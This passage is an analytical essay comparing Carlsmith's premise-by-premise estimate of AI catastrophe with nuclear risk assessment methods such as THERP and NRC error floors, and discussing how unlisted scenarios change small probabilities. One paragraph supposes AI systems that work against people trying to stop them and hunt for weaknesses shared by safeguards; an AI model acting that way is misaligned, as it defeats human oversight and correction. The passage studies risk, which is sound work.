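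Premises also lack the fixed boundaries of components such as pumps. Carlsmith could easily combine his six premises into three. Models for common-cause groups assume similar components, whereas his premises concern engineering, economics, politics and, in the last case, ethics. The premises are ordered, like an operator's successive errors, but the THERP values for such errors don't cover steps this different from one another.

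The AI systems that worry Carlsmith also differ from a nuclear accident because they would work against the people trying to stop them. Contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but "it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Like any attacker, these systems would search for a weakness that the safeguards share.

The NRC suggests a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors because analysts can't think of every cause. Carlsmith does something roughly similar when he adds a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises. Such an allowance matters more when the product is small, so a small product depends more on whether the list of routes to catastrophe was complete. One extra percentage point raises Carlsmith's 5% by a fifth, but it would make the superforecasters' product of 0.2% about six times as large.
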